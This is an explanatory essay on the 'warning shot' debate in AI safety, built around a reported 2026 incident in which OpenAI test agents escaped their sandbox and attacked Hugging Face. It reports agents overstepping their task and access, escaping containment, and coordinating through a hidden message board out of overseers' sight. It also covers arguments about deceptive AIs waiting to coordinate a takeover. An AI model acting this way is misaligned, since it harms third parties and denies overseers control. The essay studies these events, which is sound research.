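# The "warning shot" idea in AI safety: whether attacks by AI agents should change policy, and what open-weight models add to the problem

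## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the terms needed to discuss it

On 26 August 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, called a cyberattack by its own AI models a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. In AI safety, a warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that people take, or ought to take, as a reason to act against a larger danger. The attack hit Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets developers share AI models and datasets. No person ordered the attack. OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could break into software, and the models got out of the test environment. Over a weekend in July, they broke into Hugging Face's production servers.

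OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats the event as evidence that capable AI systems can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. It also predicts that many models from other developers, "including open-source ones, will soon reach comparable capabilities". If this prediction is right, repairs at OpenAI will not protect anyone from the next equally capable model, which another developer may build and anyone may be able to download.

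### Agents, weights and containment

An *agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. A developer can run one model as thousands of agents at once, each with its own task. A *frontier model* is among the most capable models that exist at the time. *Offensive cyber capability* is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to gain access.

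A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's forecast uses the more common but looser term "open source", which strictly also requires open code and information about the training. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that publishing a model's weights does not necessarily open up the process that produced them. A *hosted model* runs only on its provider's servers, so the provider can watch what people do with it, restrict them or withdraw the model.

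*Safeguards* are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour. These include refusals that a model learns in training, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, monitoring, and rules about who gets access. *Containment* is narrower and means keeping an agent's actions inside the systems its developer gave it, usually with a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. A developer can have one without the other. In the July tests, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full strength and relied on containment to make the tests safe.

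### First signs, May to early July

Most of the chronology comes from a technical report that OpenAI published alongside its statement. According to OpenAI, the trouble began in ordinary training runs two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files that its sandbox would not let it reach. It spent a long time on the problem, tried and failed to get online through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages, and left a file in that service. On 12 May, another agent that needed a different file left a note there asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found such notes on 13 May and added their own. The agents had no approved way to communicate, and they had now improvised a channel that OpenAI's investigators later called a message board.

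By 26 May, agents had used the package service to reach the open internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the board.

The next escalation came in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that researchers from UC Berkeley, the Max Planck Institute, UC Santa Barbara and Arizona State built the test from 898 real weaknesses in popular software, and that an agent has to turn each reported weakness into a working attack. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The test continued for another week, until the agents'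 traffic overwhelmed the package service late on 4 July. OpenAI investigated on 5 July, found that the agents had gained administrator control, took the service offline and revoked their credentials. Rebuilding the service also unintentionally wiped the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July.

The technical report seems inconsistent about who at OpenAI knew that agents were using the package service as a message board. It records that responders saw this on 27 June, but also states that in early July the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents were aware of neither the board nor its significance. Both statements can be true if the responders' observation never reached those leaders. In that case, the people who let the tests resume did not know about the board even though someone else at OpenAI did.

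### The attack of 11 to 13 July

Within about a day, the agents had rebuilt what they had lost. On 8 July one of them found a new way to leave messages in the package service, and agents got back onto the internet. They looked for anything that would help them pass the test and guessed that Hugging Face might host some of it. On 9 July an agent broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company. The agents later used the application as a base outside OpenAI. On 10 July an agent found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face user credentials and posted them for the others.

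The break-in itself began on 11 July. Agents combined the exposed credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and by that evening they were running their own commands on its production machines. In under 13 hours they went from a single machine to administrator-level control in several clusters (groups of linked servers). Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* quotes unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that a talented human hacker would typically need a couple of weeks for an attack like this. Their estimate is rough and no published comparison supports it, but the 13-hour figure comes from OpenAI's own logs.

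Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, but the attack had already shrunk by then. A large share of the agent runs, including those of the main coordinators, stopped together around the start of 12 July, and the outside investigators who later reviewed the records could not tell why. So the defenders' work may be only part of the reason the attack ended when it did.

According to OpenAI, agents running on two models took part. Agents running on an internal research model did most of the work. OpenAI had trained this model, which was similar in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol, to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Agents running on GPT‑5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy, had a smaller role. One repeated the break-in on a different Hugging Face server, and others copied small amounts of private data. The version sold to customers had safeguards that the tested version lacked.

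OpenAI's public description of the first model changed. OpenAI (2026), in its first admission on 21 July, called it "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggested that it was due for release. A week later the company added that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. A source in the Business Standard report counted three models. OpenAI's technical report mentions a third, a relative of its later Astra model, but places it in a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. This may explain the discrepancy, but the source's description of the extra model, as misaligned and trained without some of the usual techniques, is too vague to confirm it.

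### How many agents, and how many refused

The best figures on scale come from outside OpenAI. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, with a colleague from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the new message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

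OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If that means at least 20,000, the 1,200 agents on the board were no more than about 6 per cent of the total, and they were disproportionately the ones with tasks that turned out to be impossible. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. The overall ratio of 700 to 1,200 understates how readily agents joined, probably because many of the 1,200 were not active on the board when the attack took off.

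Hugging Face, as the target, counted the attacker's actions instead. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives more than 17,000 recorded events. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the company's later reconstruction recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, with about two and a half days of activity inside Hugging Face itself. These totals cannot usefully be added to METR's count of messages or divided by its count of agents. However, the two organisations' figures are of the same order of magnitude and come from separate records.

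Readers can fairly question how far to trust the METR investigation. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, which left out both the first signs in May and the later intrusion into its own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit. In the LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, one commenter blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that, because the transcripts were so long, they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also acknowledge that a small part of the activity was missing from their data. The counts of agents and messages seem the most reliable findings, since they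 come from a dump of the message board itself. Claims about what share of the agents reasoned in a particular way deserve more caution.

Some agents refused to take part, according to their chains of thought, the text in which a model works out what to do next. One agent read the board, concluded that this was "clearly infrastructure hacking", and added, "We should not." Another called the others' actions unethical and declined to join them. Agents also argued over tactics. One proposed sending a polite email to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and invited the others to consent or veto, but was told not to send it. A few agents took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data.

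Other objections lasted only minutes. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its instructions did not cover harming a real company's systems. Then a second agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this for authorisation and carried on, although the second had no more authority than it did. According to METR, agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Some agents did refuse, but over 90 per cent of the established agents joined, and the refusals did not stop the attack.

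### What the agents reached

At Hugging Face, agents ran commands on 41 production servers and gained complete control of at least one production machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging platform. A hostile intruder could have done much more with that access. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to it, but no release included anything from that change.

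The damage to customers was small by comparison. According to Hugging Face's fuller account, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or to a related test, CyberGym. The only customer records they read were operational data about search queries. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and it found its published software packages clean. The clean packages matter more than the five datasets, because a poisoned package could have spread to anyone who downloaded it.

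Agents also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. Modal confirmed that the break-in to its customer's application had not compromised its own platform. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or its customers' data.

Agents compromised OpenAI's internal research systems more severely. Between 13 and 19 July, after the Hugging Face attack had ended, they turned back to their developer's network and gained full administrator control of a research cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool.

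### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, announcing on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out an intrusion into its production infrastructure from start to finish. It had detected the attack with the help of AI tools, used an open-weight model to analyze the logs, and reported it to law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible.

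The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected any of OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged odd activity involving the package service's credentials. Investigators began stopping the ExploitGym runs, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face again so that it could replace the credentials, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

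Hugging Face had published its account and gone to the authorities five days before anyone named OpenAI. Because a stunt would have needed Hugging Face's cooperation, this timing is also the best answer to the suspicion that OpenAI staged or exaggerated the story to make its models look formidable. Willison counted 81 uses of the word "marketing" in one online discussion of OpenAI's admission.

When OpenAI "knew" is harder to establish. Its statement of 21 July said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but press reports differed. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, relaying Reuters, reported that OpenAI made the connection only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July, and that the two companies first communicated on 20 July, after Hugging Face had gone to the FBI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging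 Face its models were behind*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's confirmation came roughly ten days after the intrusion. OpenAI told Reuters that the agency's reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not say what they were. The date of first contact may be one of them, given the enquiry of 17 July.

OpenAI's later technical report supports the main point of these stories. Hugging Face found and stopped the attack by itself, nearly a week before OpenAI discovered the agents' activity in its own network on 19 July.

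Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, read the August report as an admission that OpenAI knew by late May that its models were reaching the internet. In OpenAI's more careful wording, a team had observed this, but the company had not yet understood the wider implications. OpenAI does concede that some early signals should have prompted it to respond sooner.

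Another Reuters report, published by The Straits Times in September as *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, describes a warning sign that OpenAI seems to have missed. The independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and had been sending strangely formatted files to the company's servers since 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought it looked like an attempt to map the network for ways in, although there is no sign that it succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event. Its report describes an agent using an exposed credential that day to search for a file, but does not mention any probing. The public record may well have other gaps. A lawsuit that California filed in November 2026 alleges, in a claim no court has tested, that OpenAI told investigators of more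 than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents, compared with 27 that it had made public.

### Undirected harm and misuse

*Misuse* is harm that a person directs an AI system to do. The attack on Hugging Face was not misuse, because nobody told the agents to break into Hugging Face. The case is not clear-cut, though, because people at OpenAI did instruct the agents to break into software and had made them less likely to refuse.

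Hugging Face could not tell the difference from the logs either. In its first disclosure, it wondered whether the attacker was using a hosted model with its restrictions defeated or an open-weight model that had none, both of which would imply that a person was behind the attack. After OpenAI's admission, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that he had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, and that he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it was still updating in September, OpenAI explains that it first understood the incident mainly as a security matter but later attributed the intrusion to misaligned models, meaning models that pursue a goal in ways their developer did not intend.

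The two problems call for different remedies. Better containment makes a developer's own agents less likely to break into someone else's servers without being told to, but it doesn't stop a person from deliberately attacking a target with an equally capable model. OpenAI's August statement lists such deliberate attacks as a separate risk that will grow as the capability spreads.

Calling the harm undirected also leaves open who should be held responsible for it. Schneier, a security writer, asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of control. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the worm, a self-copying program, in 1988, and a jury convicted him under the same Act even though he had not set out to cause damage. The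 cases differ in at least one way, because Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, while no evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's.

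## What counts as a warning shot

People in AI safety had been arguing about the phrase "warning shot" for more than six years when OpenAI used it for the July attack on Hugging Face. They disagree about how much harm an incident must do to count, and about whether anyone has to take notice of it. The attack was at least the fourth warning shot in nine months by some definitions, while others imply that the world has not had one yet.

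### Definitions that depend on how people react

Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, asked other researchers for examples of events that would make a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss). He later defined "substantial" as more than half of the relevant people who were sceptical or dismissive at the time. His example was an AI about as clever as a very clever politician that tries to take over the world but gets only as far as North Korea before someone stops it.

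This standard is hard to meet. One commenter replied that COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about worse pandemics, and that under it the world might never again see a warning shot for any existential risk. Another could think of only one event that might qualify, an asteroid that humanity had to deflect, and then doubted that it would.

Kokotajlo agreed that events which convince perhaps 10 per cent of sceptics are also worth thinking about. He also called his definition unfair in one respect, because it covered only single events. He wrote that a series of minor incidents that gradually won over most sceptics would be just as good and much more likely.

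A later post on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, required more than worry. It defined a "convincing" warning shot as one after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. The post also describes a researcher who said that an AI would have to take control of a data centre to change their mind. The post's author thought this would probably be too late. In July 2026, agents took full administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. A cluster is much smaller than a data centre, but the example suggests that an incident can come quite close to meeting someone's stated condition without anyone announcing a change of mind.

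The same post reports figures from a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, which brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1 per cent. They said they would raise this to 1 per cent if an evaluation group found that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25 per cent after a series of escalating incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. The participants who were already worried said such incidents would lower their estimate, apparently because they expected the incidents to make society more careful.

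People are not very good at predicting how a disaster would change their minds, so these answers are weak evidence about what would happen. They do suggest that a deadlier event isn't always more persuasive, since the sceptics expected to learn more from a test result that hurt nobody than from 100,000 deaths.

### Definitions that depend on the event

*What is a "warning shot"?*, a page on AISafety.info, a reference site run by specialists and volunteers, distinguishes a broad sense of the term from a narrow one. The broad sense covers any AI-caused event that inspires concern, while the narrow sense covers only events with disastrous consequences, such as mass death. An AI's attempt to break out of its safeguards, caught before it did any harm, would be a warning shot only in the broad sense. The same is true of the attack on Hugging Face, which did some harm but nothing like mass death.

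Hubinger's *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* started a long argument about whether AI would give any warning before a disaster. During it, he proposed defining a warning shot for a particular problem as a situation in which a deployed model causes obvious, real-world harm because of that problem. A deployed model that misbehaves while actively trying to avoid detection would count, but deception that a developer finds in a laboratory test would not. A critic in the same discussion would also have counted laboratory findings.

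Naming the problem is an improvement, because an incident that warns of one danger can be very weak evidence of another. If a criminal uses an AI to steal records, that is a warning about misuse, but it doesn't show that the AI would steal anything on its own.

The word "deployed" makes the Hugging Face case hard to classify, however. The July attack did real harm to an outside company, but the models were still being tested, and OpenAI had never meant to release the one that carried out most of the attack. Hubinger's definition seems to rest on the assumption that a model in a test can't do obvious harm in the outside world. That assumption was wrong in this case, so the attack should probably still count as a warning shot.

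*Preparing for a warning shot*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term more broadly, as a public display of misalignment that falls short of an existential catastrophe. The display does not have to hurt or persuade anyone. After July, two readers commented that the Hugging Face incident seemed to be what the essay had described.

Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, treat warning shots more as signals to monitor. IST's *Q&A* (2026) introduces their framework for monitoring loss of control over AI. The framework sets out how to track warning shots and report them to policymakers before it is too late to act.

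These definitions differ in practice when an event prompts no response. If a warning shot is an event that changes minds, an ignored warning shot is a contradiction in terms. Nobody can recognise one on the day it happens either, because they have to wait to see how many people it persuades. Strictly speaking, the event doesn't even have to be an incident. One reply to Kokotajlo suggested that a very well-written book could change enough minds. He answered that a few great books already existed and had not moved anything like half of the sceptics, but he did not say that a book couldn't count.

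If a warning shot is instead an event that gives people good *reason* to worry, they can ignore it and be blamed for that. OpenAI seems to have used the phrase this way, since on 26 August it could hardly have known how many sceptics the attack would convert. But applying this definition requires judging what the event is evidence of, and people disagree about that for much the same reasons they disagreed about the danger in the first place. A survey could settle whether half of the sceptics have changed their minds, but not whether the event gave them good reason to.

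### Gwern's objection

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern thinks that the whole idea is confused. He wrote the piece after looking back at Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that had threatened its users. He objects that a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation, since the same event can look like a warning to one person and a minor bug that the company can easily patch to another. Somebody who promises to worry once there is a warning shot is therefore promising to be "convinced of a risk by an event which convinces me of that risk".

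Gwern argues that in a warning shot, by definition, nothing bad happens. If soldiers at a checkpoint fire a warning shot, and then kill the people in a car that drives on, nobody reports that the passengers died of a warning shot. Gwern concludes that a real warning shot from an AI will look amateurish or even adorable. Sydney's threats were funny because everyone knew it could not carry them out. Gwern compares this with a small child who coldly threatens to kill a parent. Adults laugh because they know that nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but the same story is chilling to a parent who has reason to fear that their child won't. Nobody has similar reason to be confident about how AI systems will turn out.

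After a near miss, people can decide that they came too close, or that the danger was overblown because nothing happened. Gwern's example is the Cold War, in which officers several times almost ordered a nuclear attack. Some people think the world was terrifyingly lucky, while others take this history as proof that the system worked, because no city has suffered a nuclear attack since the Second World War. In industry, safety researchers call the second reaction the *normalisation of deviance*, in which each fault that passes without consequences makes the next one seem acceptable. Investigators always find a string of warnings after a major accident because the warnings did occur, and the people involved had reasons to ignore them.

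I think Gwern's point about circularity works well against definitions like Kokotajlo's.

The circularity objection is weaker against definitions that name the event beforehand. If a sceptic says in advance that an agent breaking into another company would change their mind, holding them to it is not circular. *Preparing for a warning shot* recommends making such predictions and commitments before anyone knows whose interests the incident will hurt. Few people make precise ones. The essay quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had said that much more significant action might become necessary but would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger", without saying what that evidence would look like.

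Gwern also sets the level of harm too low. The attack on Hugging Face involved a real victim and real servers, and few people found it adorable, but it could have been far worse. An incident can do enough damage for people to take it seriously, leave plenty of time to act, and still count as a warning.

### Whether warnings come before disaster

In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, Kokotajlo asked for scenarios because he doubted there were any good ones. An AI that gives a warning has to be capable enough to frighten people but not capable enough to succeed. He called the range between the two very narrow, and added that a system inside it would probably realise it could not yet succeed and wait. The most plausible exception he could find was an AI with little to gain from waiting, which tries to escape on a 1 per cent chance of success and gets part of the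 way. He put the probability of something like this at about 5 per cent.

Hubinger reached a similar conclusion through an economic argument. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so he expected the first developer to run many copies of its model, and most other organisations to buy or imitate that model instead of starting from scratch. The world's advanced AIs would then be aligned to about the same degree. A lone deceptive AI might act too soon because its developer could replace it or a rival AI could move first, but it has less reason to hurry if the replacement and the rival have similar goals. If the world's advanced AIs were misaligned and hid it, they could therefore all wait for the best moment and act together, and humanity might not recover.

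His main critic questioned several of these steps. Two misaligned systems built the same way need not share goals. Humans are also very similar to one another, and they still fail to coordinate. They also constantly deceive each other without waiting until they can take over the world, and the critic saw no reason to expect more patience from AIs. On this view, a world with no warnings would require a sudden jump from AIs that can barely deceive anyone to AIs that can carry out a coordinated plot.

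Kokotajlo disagreed about the jump. He separated three abilities: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether one is yet able to take over. All three could improve gradually. As long as AIs can deceive people and judge their own chances before they can take over, none will try until it is likely to succeed. He compared this to a mutiny. A captain may get no warning even if disloyalty spreads gradually, because the disloyal sailors keep quiet until there are enough of them.

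It turned out that they had different incidents in mind. The critic assigned probabilities to four levels of warning, assuming that capabilities grow without jumps and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AIs can do such damage:

| Level of warning | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, mostly a loss of trust | A cleaning robot knowingly sweeps dust under the rug | 95% |
| Moderate, comparable to a crime | An AI embezzles money from a company | 90% |
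| Major, with a lot of damage | An AI blows up a building and hides the plan from its users | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | An AI tries to stage coups in several countries | 20% |

Kokotajlo accepted that weaker warnings were likely but doubted that they would make institutions much more careful. The critic expected that they would. So although the dispute began over how AIs would behave, they mainly disagreed about how people would respond.

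*Preparing for a warning shot* adds reasons from more recent AI development why warning shots might happen. Developers retrain and replace their models often, so a misaligned model may expect to lose its goals before it is strong enough to win, and may try something desperate. Capabilities are also uneven, and a model that is very good at some tasks and poor at others could misjudge its chances. Slow or stalled progress would leave more time for things to go wrong on a small scale. The essay argues only that the old assumption against high-profile warnings has weakened, not that such warnings are likely.

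The events of July fit the critic's forecast fairly well. Breaking into a company's servers is a crime when a person does it, which puts the attack at about the second level in the table. The agents also showed little patience, leaving notes for each other in a shared service and setting off alerts for weeks. Hubinger's view gets some support from how quickly copies of two models joined a common effort, although a few copies refused.

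None of this refutes the argument about patient systems. An AI that was hiding its intentions and waiting would not have caused an incident in July, so the attack can't show whether such systems exist. This makes the argument hard to test before it is too late, which is a fair complaint but not a reason to think it false. One of the 2020 replies described a possible middle course, in which developers gradually eliminate the clumsy failures until only the patient, treacherous ones are left. Whether the clumsy failures serve as a warning then depends on how far people are willing to generalise from them.

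*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any warning will almost certainly come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence, because a superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes. It also argues that people may draw the wrong lesson from the warning. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they had to hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

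### Eight criteria for a warning that works

A framework that appeared on LessWrong in 2026 takes up the question of what makes people act. Its authors find the case for an immediate halt to more capable general AI convincing, and they ask which incidents might bring about an effective response. They list eight criteria:

- *Likely*: the event is plausible, given what people know now.
- *Timely*: it happens while a preventive response is still possible.
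- *Visceral*: people notice it, and it makes an impression on them.
- *Sudden*: it happens quickly enough to create a shared moment. Otherwise people get used to each small change.
- *Unexpected*: it falls well outside what the audience thought plausible.
- *Attributed to AI*: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not this is true.
- *Backlash*: it makes people hostile to further AI development and not more enthusiastic about it.
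- *Response available*: a well-formed and legitimate policy already exists, and people in a good position are advocating it.

The paper grades several possible disasters on all but the last criterion, which depends more on the state of politics than on the incident. A pandemic that someone caused with the help of AI would be visceral and sudden, but investigators might never trace it to AI. Footage of armed robots controlling a crowd would shock people, but viewers might blame the police and the manufacturer. For cyberattacks, the paper compares two real cases that did not involve AI. Hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, and few people outside the security world remember it. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline stopped supplying fuel to the south-eastern United States after an attack with *ransomware*, software that locks up a victim's data or systems until the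 victim pays. The attackers never touched the pipeline's controls, but drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved. Disruption to daily life seems to matter more than technical sophistication.

The authors conclude that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response, and that nobody should wait for one.

The criteria measure how persuasive an incident is rather than how much evidence it provides. An incident wrongly blamed on AI could pass the attribution test, while a very informative incident would fail to qualify if nobody found it visceral. The backlash criterion also assumes a particular view of the right response. Someone who thinks better computer security is the answer to AI-assisted hacking would see a large investment in security as a success, but it would count as a failure under this criterion.

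Two of the criteria also conflict slightly, because an incident has to surprise its audience, but someone must have expected it well enough to have a policy ready. *The AI Safety community*, another LessWrong post, accepts this and argues for building policy options, coalitions and channels to decision-makers in advance. It also recommends incident reporting, evaluations and protected channels for whistleblowers to detect warnings that would otherwise be missed. Trying to detect missed warnings makes sense only if a warning can exist before anyone reacts to it.

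### Four incidents against the definitions

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), a Substack essay from early August, argues that little about the Hugging Face attack was new and that officials had missed a series of earlier warnings. The facts about the three earlier incidents below come from the essay.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that GTG-1002, a Chinese state hacking group, had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to automate about 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful operations. The story made front pages. Less than a month later the urgency had gone, and the largest response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

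Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities. AI did about 75 per cent of the work. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence, and took administrative control of the infrastructure behind Jalisco state's IT systems. In May, the security company Dragos reported a related breach at a large municipal water utility. The attackers had shown no prior interest in the utility's physical equipment, but Claude identified the equipment's control systems unprompted and planned a way to reach them. The attempt failed.

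JadePuffer is a ransomware operation that came to light on 1 July 2026. The security company Sysdig described it as the first documented attacker to automate the whole process with an AI agent. It was still at large in August.

All four incidents meet the likelihood criterion because they happened, but nobody can yet tell whether they were timely. The table compares them with the other definitions and criteria. Most entries are judgements, and several are open to dispute.

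| | GTG-1002 | Mexican agencies | JadePuffer | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over half of sceptics change their minds | No sign | No sign | No sign | No sign |
| Over half of policymakers want to stop AI development | No sign | No sign | No sign | No sign |
| A deployed model does obvious harm through misalignment | No, misuse | No, mainly misuse | Probably misuse | Harm, but not deployed |
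| Public display of misalignment | No | Perhaps, at the water utility | Probably not | Yes |
| Inspires concern | Yes, briefly | Mostly among specialists | Mostly among specialists | Yes |
| Disastrous harm, such as mass death | No | No | No | No |
| Visceral | Somewhat | For the victims | Hardly | As a story, yes |
| Sudden | Yes | No, over months | Unclear | Yes |
| Unexpected | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, to many officials |
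| Attributed to AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backlash against AI development | Little | Little | Little | Some, mainly at OpenAI |

No incident meets either of the 50 per cent standards, and none was a disaster in the narrow sense. The Mexican breaches should have mattered most based on harm, because they involved hundreds of millions of personal records. The attack on Hugging Face was trivial by comparison, reaching five customer datasets.

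The Hugging Face incident stands out mainly in the table's rows about misalignment. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* is right that AI agents had already shown they could carry out most of an attack. But people chose the targets in the earlier attacks, or probably did, and nobody did in July. The essay also mentions a closer precedent. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had escaped its test environment, reached the internet and posted on public web pages without instruction. Anyone who read that disclosure had little reason to be surprised that a model could escape. The July incident added a serious break-in at another company. The essay grants in a footnote that the use of a previously unknown software flaw was new and noteworthy.

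### Whether the developer's word made the difference

According to the essay, officials listened because the AI companies, which have authority on the subject, stressed that the incidents mattered. Only a few specialist outlets covered JadePuffer. The escape of Mythos Preview was described deep in a 244-page document. Anthropic never issued a separate alert about the Mexican breaches, and the details came from lesser-known security firms.

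GTG-1002 is the obvious problem for this theory. Anthropic announced it prominently and the press covered it, but attention faded within weeks. So a developer's emphasis is not enough to make an incident last. Anthropic also gave readers a reason to want more AI. It publicly defended continuing to release models that people could misuse on such a scale, arguing that the same abilities made Claude crucial for cyber defence.

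The dates don't fit a simple version of the theory either, because OpenAI's use of the phrase "warning shot" on 26 August came too late to cause the events of early August. The Future of Life Institute's *Newsletter archive* shows that the campaign group titled its 1 August issue "The most urgent warning shot yet". On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told it to preserve its records.

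OpenAI's admission on 21 July could have drawn more attention to the attack, which Hugging Face had disclosed five days earlier. Comparing the coverage before and after OpenAI came forward would be a good test of how much the developer's voice added, but *What Makes a Warning Shot?* does not make that comparison. Even if attention did jump on 21 July, the developer's authority may not be the reason, because the admission also told officials whom to blame. The attorneys general accused OpenAI of having "unleashed" an experimental AI without reasonable controls, and they cited press reports of red flags inside the company rather than deferring to OpenAI's view.

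This seems to me the better explanation of the contrast with the earlier cases.

The other attacks were blamed on a foreign intelligence service or on criminals whom nobody had caught. After the July incident, officials had an American company they could summon, question and sue. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations, and Meta disclosed another on 6 August. Kokotajlo had acknowledged in 2020 that a series of smaller incidents could count for as much as one decisive event.

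Four incidents that differ in so many ways are too few to isolate the effect of the developer's account. It probably helped, because without OpenAI's logs the public would not have known that the attackers were test agents that no person had sent. This dependence on developers is itself a problem, because a developer often holds the only evidence that no person directed an incident, and chooses whether to publish it in an announcement or late in a long technical document.

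## What the incident is evidence for

People cite the July attack on Hugging Face as evidence for three claims: that AI agents can carry out serious cyberattacks, that they will do so when no person has told them to, and, most boldly, that this points towards a catastrophic loss of human control over AI. The records of the attack nearly settle the first claim. They also document an attack that no person directed, though it happened in a test with some unusual features. They provide much less direct evidence about the third claim, which is the subject of most of the disagreement about the incident.

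### What the agents could do

The evidence of the agents' ability does not come only from OpenAI, because Hugging Face detected the break-in from its own records before it knew whose agents were behind it. OpenAI says that JFrog, which makes the package software the agents broke into, worked with it to reproduce the flaws and test repairs. Several of these flaws were previously unknown, and the agents found them without help, which is generally harder than exploiting a published flaw.

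However, OpenAI allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum ability. The agents that could work longest were the most likely to end up on the improvised message board. Wijk and colleagues, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, think that by working together the agents reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They acknowledge that some of the coordination may only have distracted the agents. The attack is therefore good evidence about what hundreds of cooperating agents with large computing budgets can do, and weaker evidence about one agent on an ordinary subscription.

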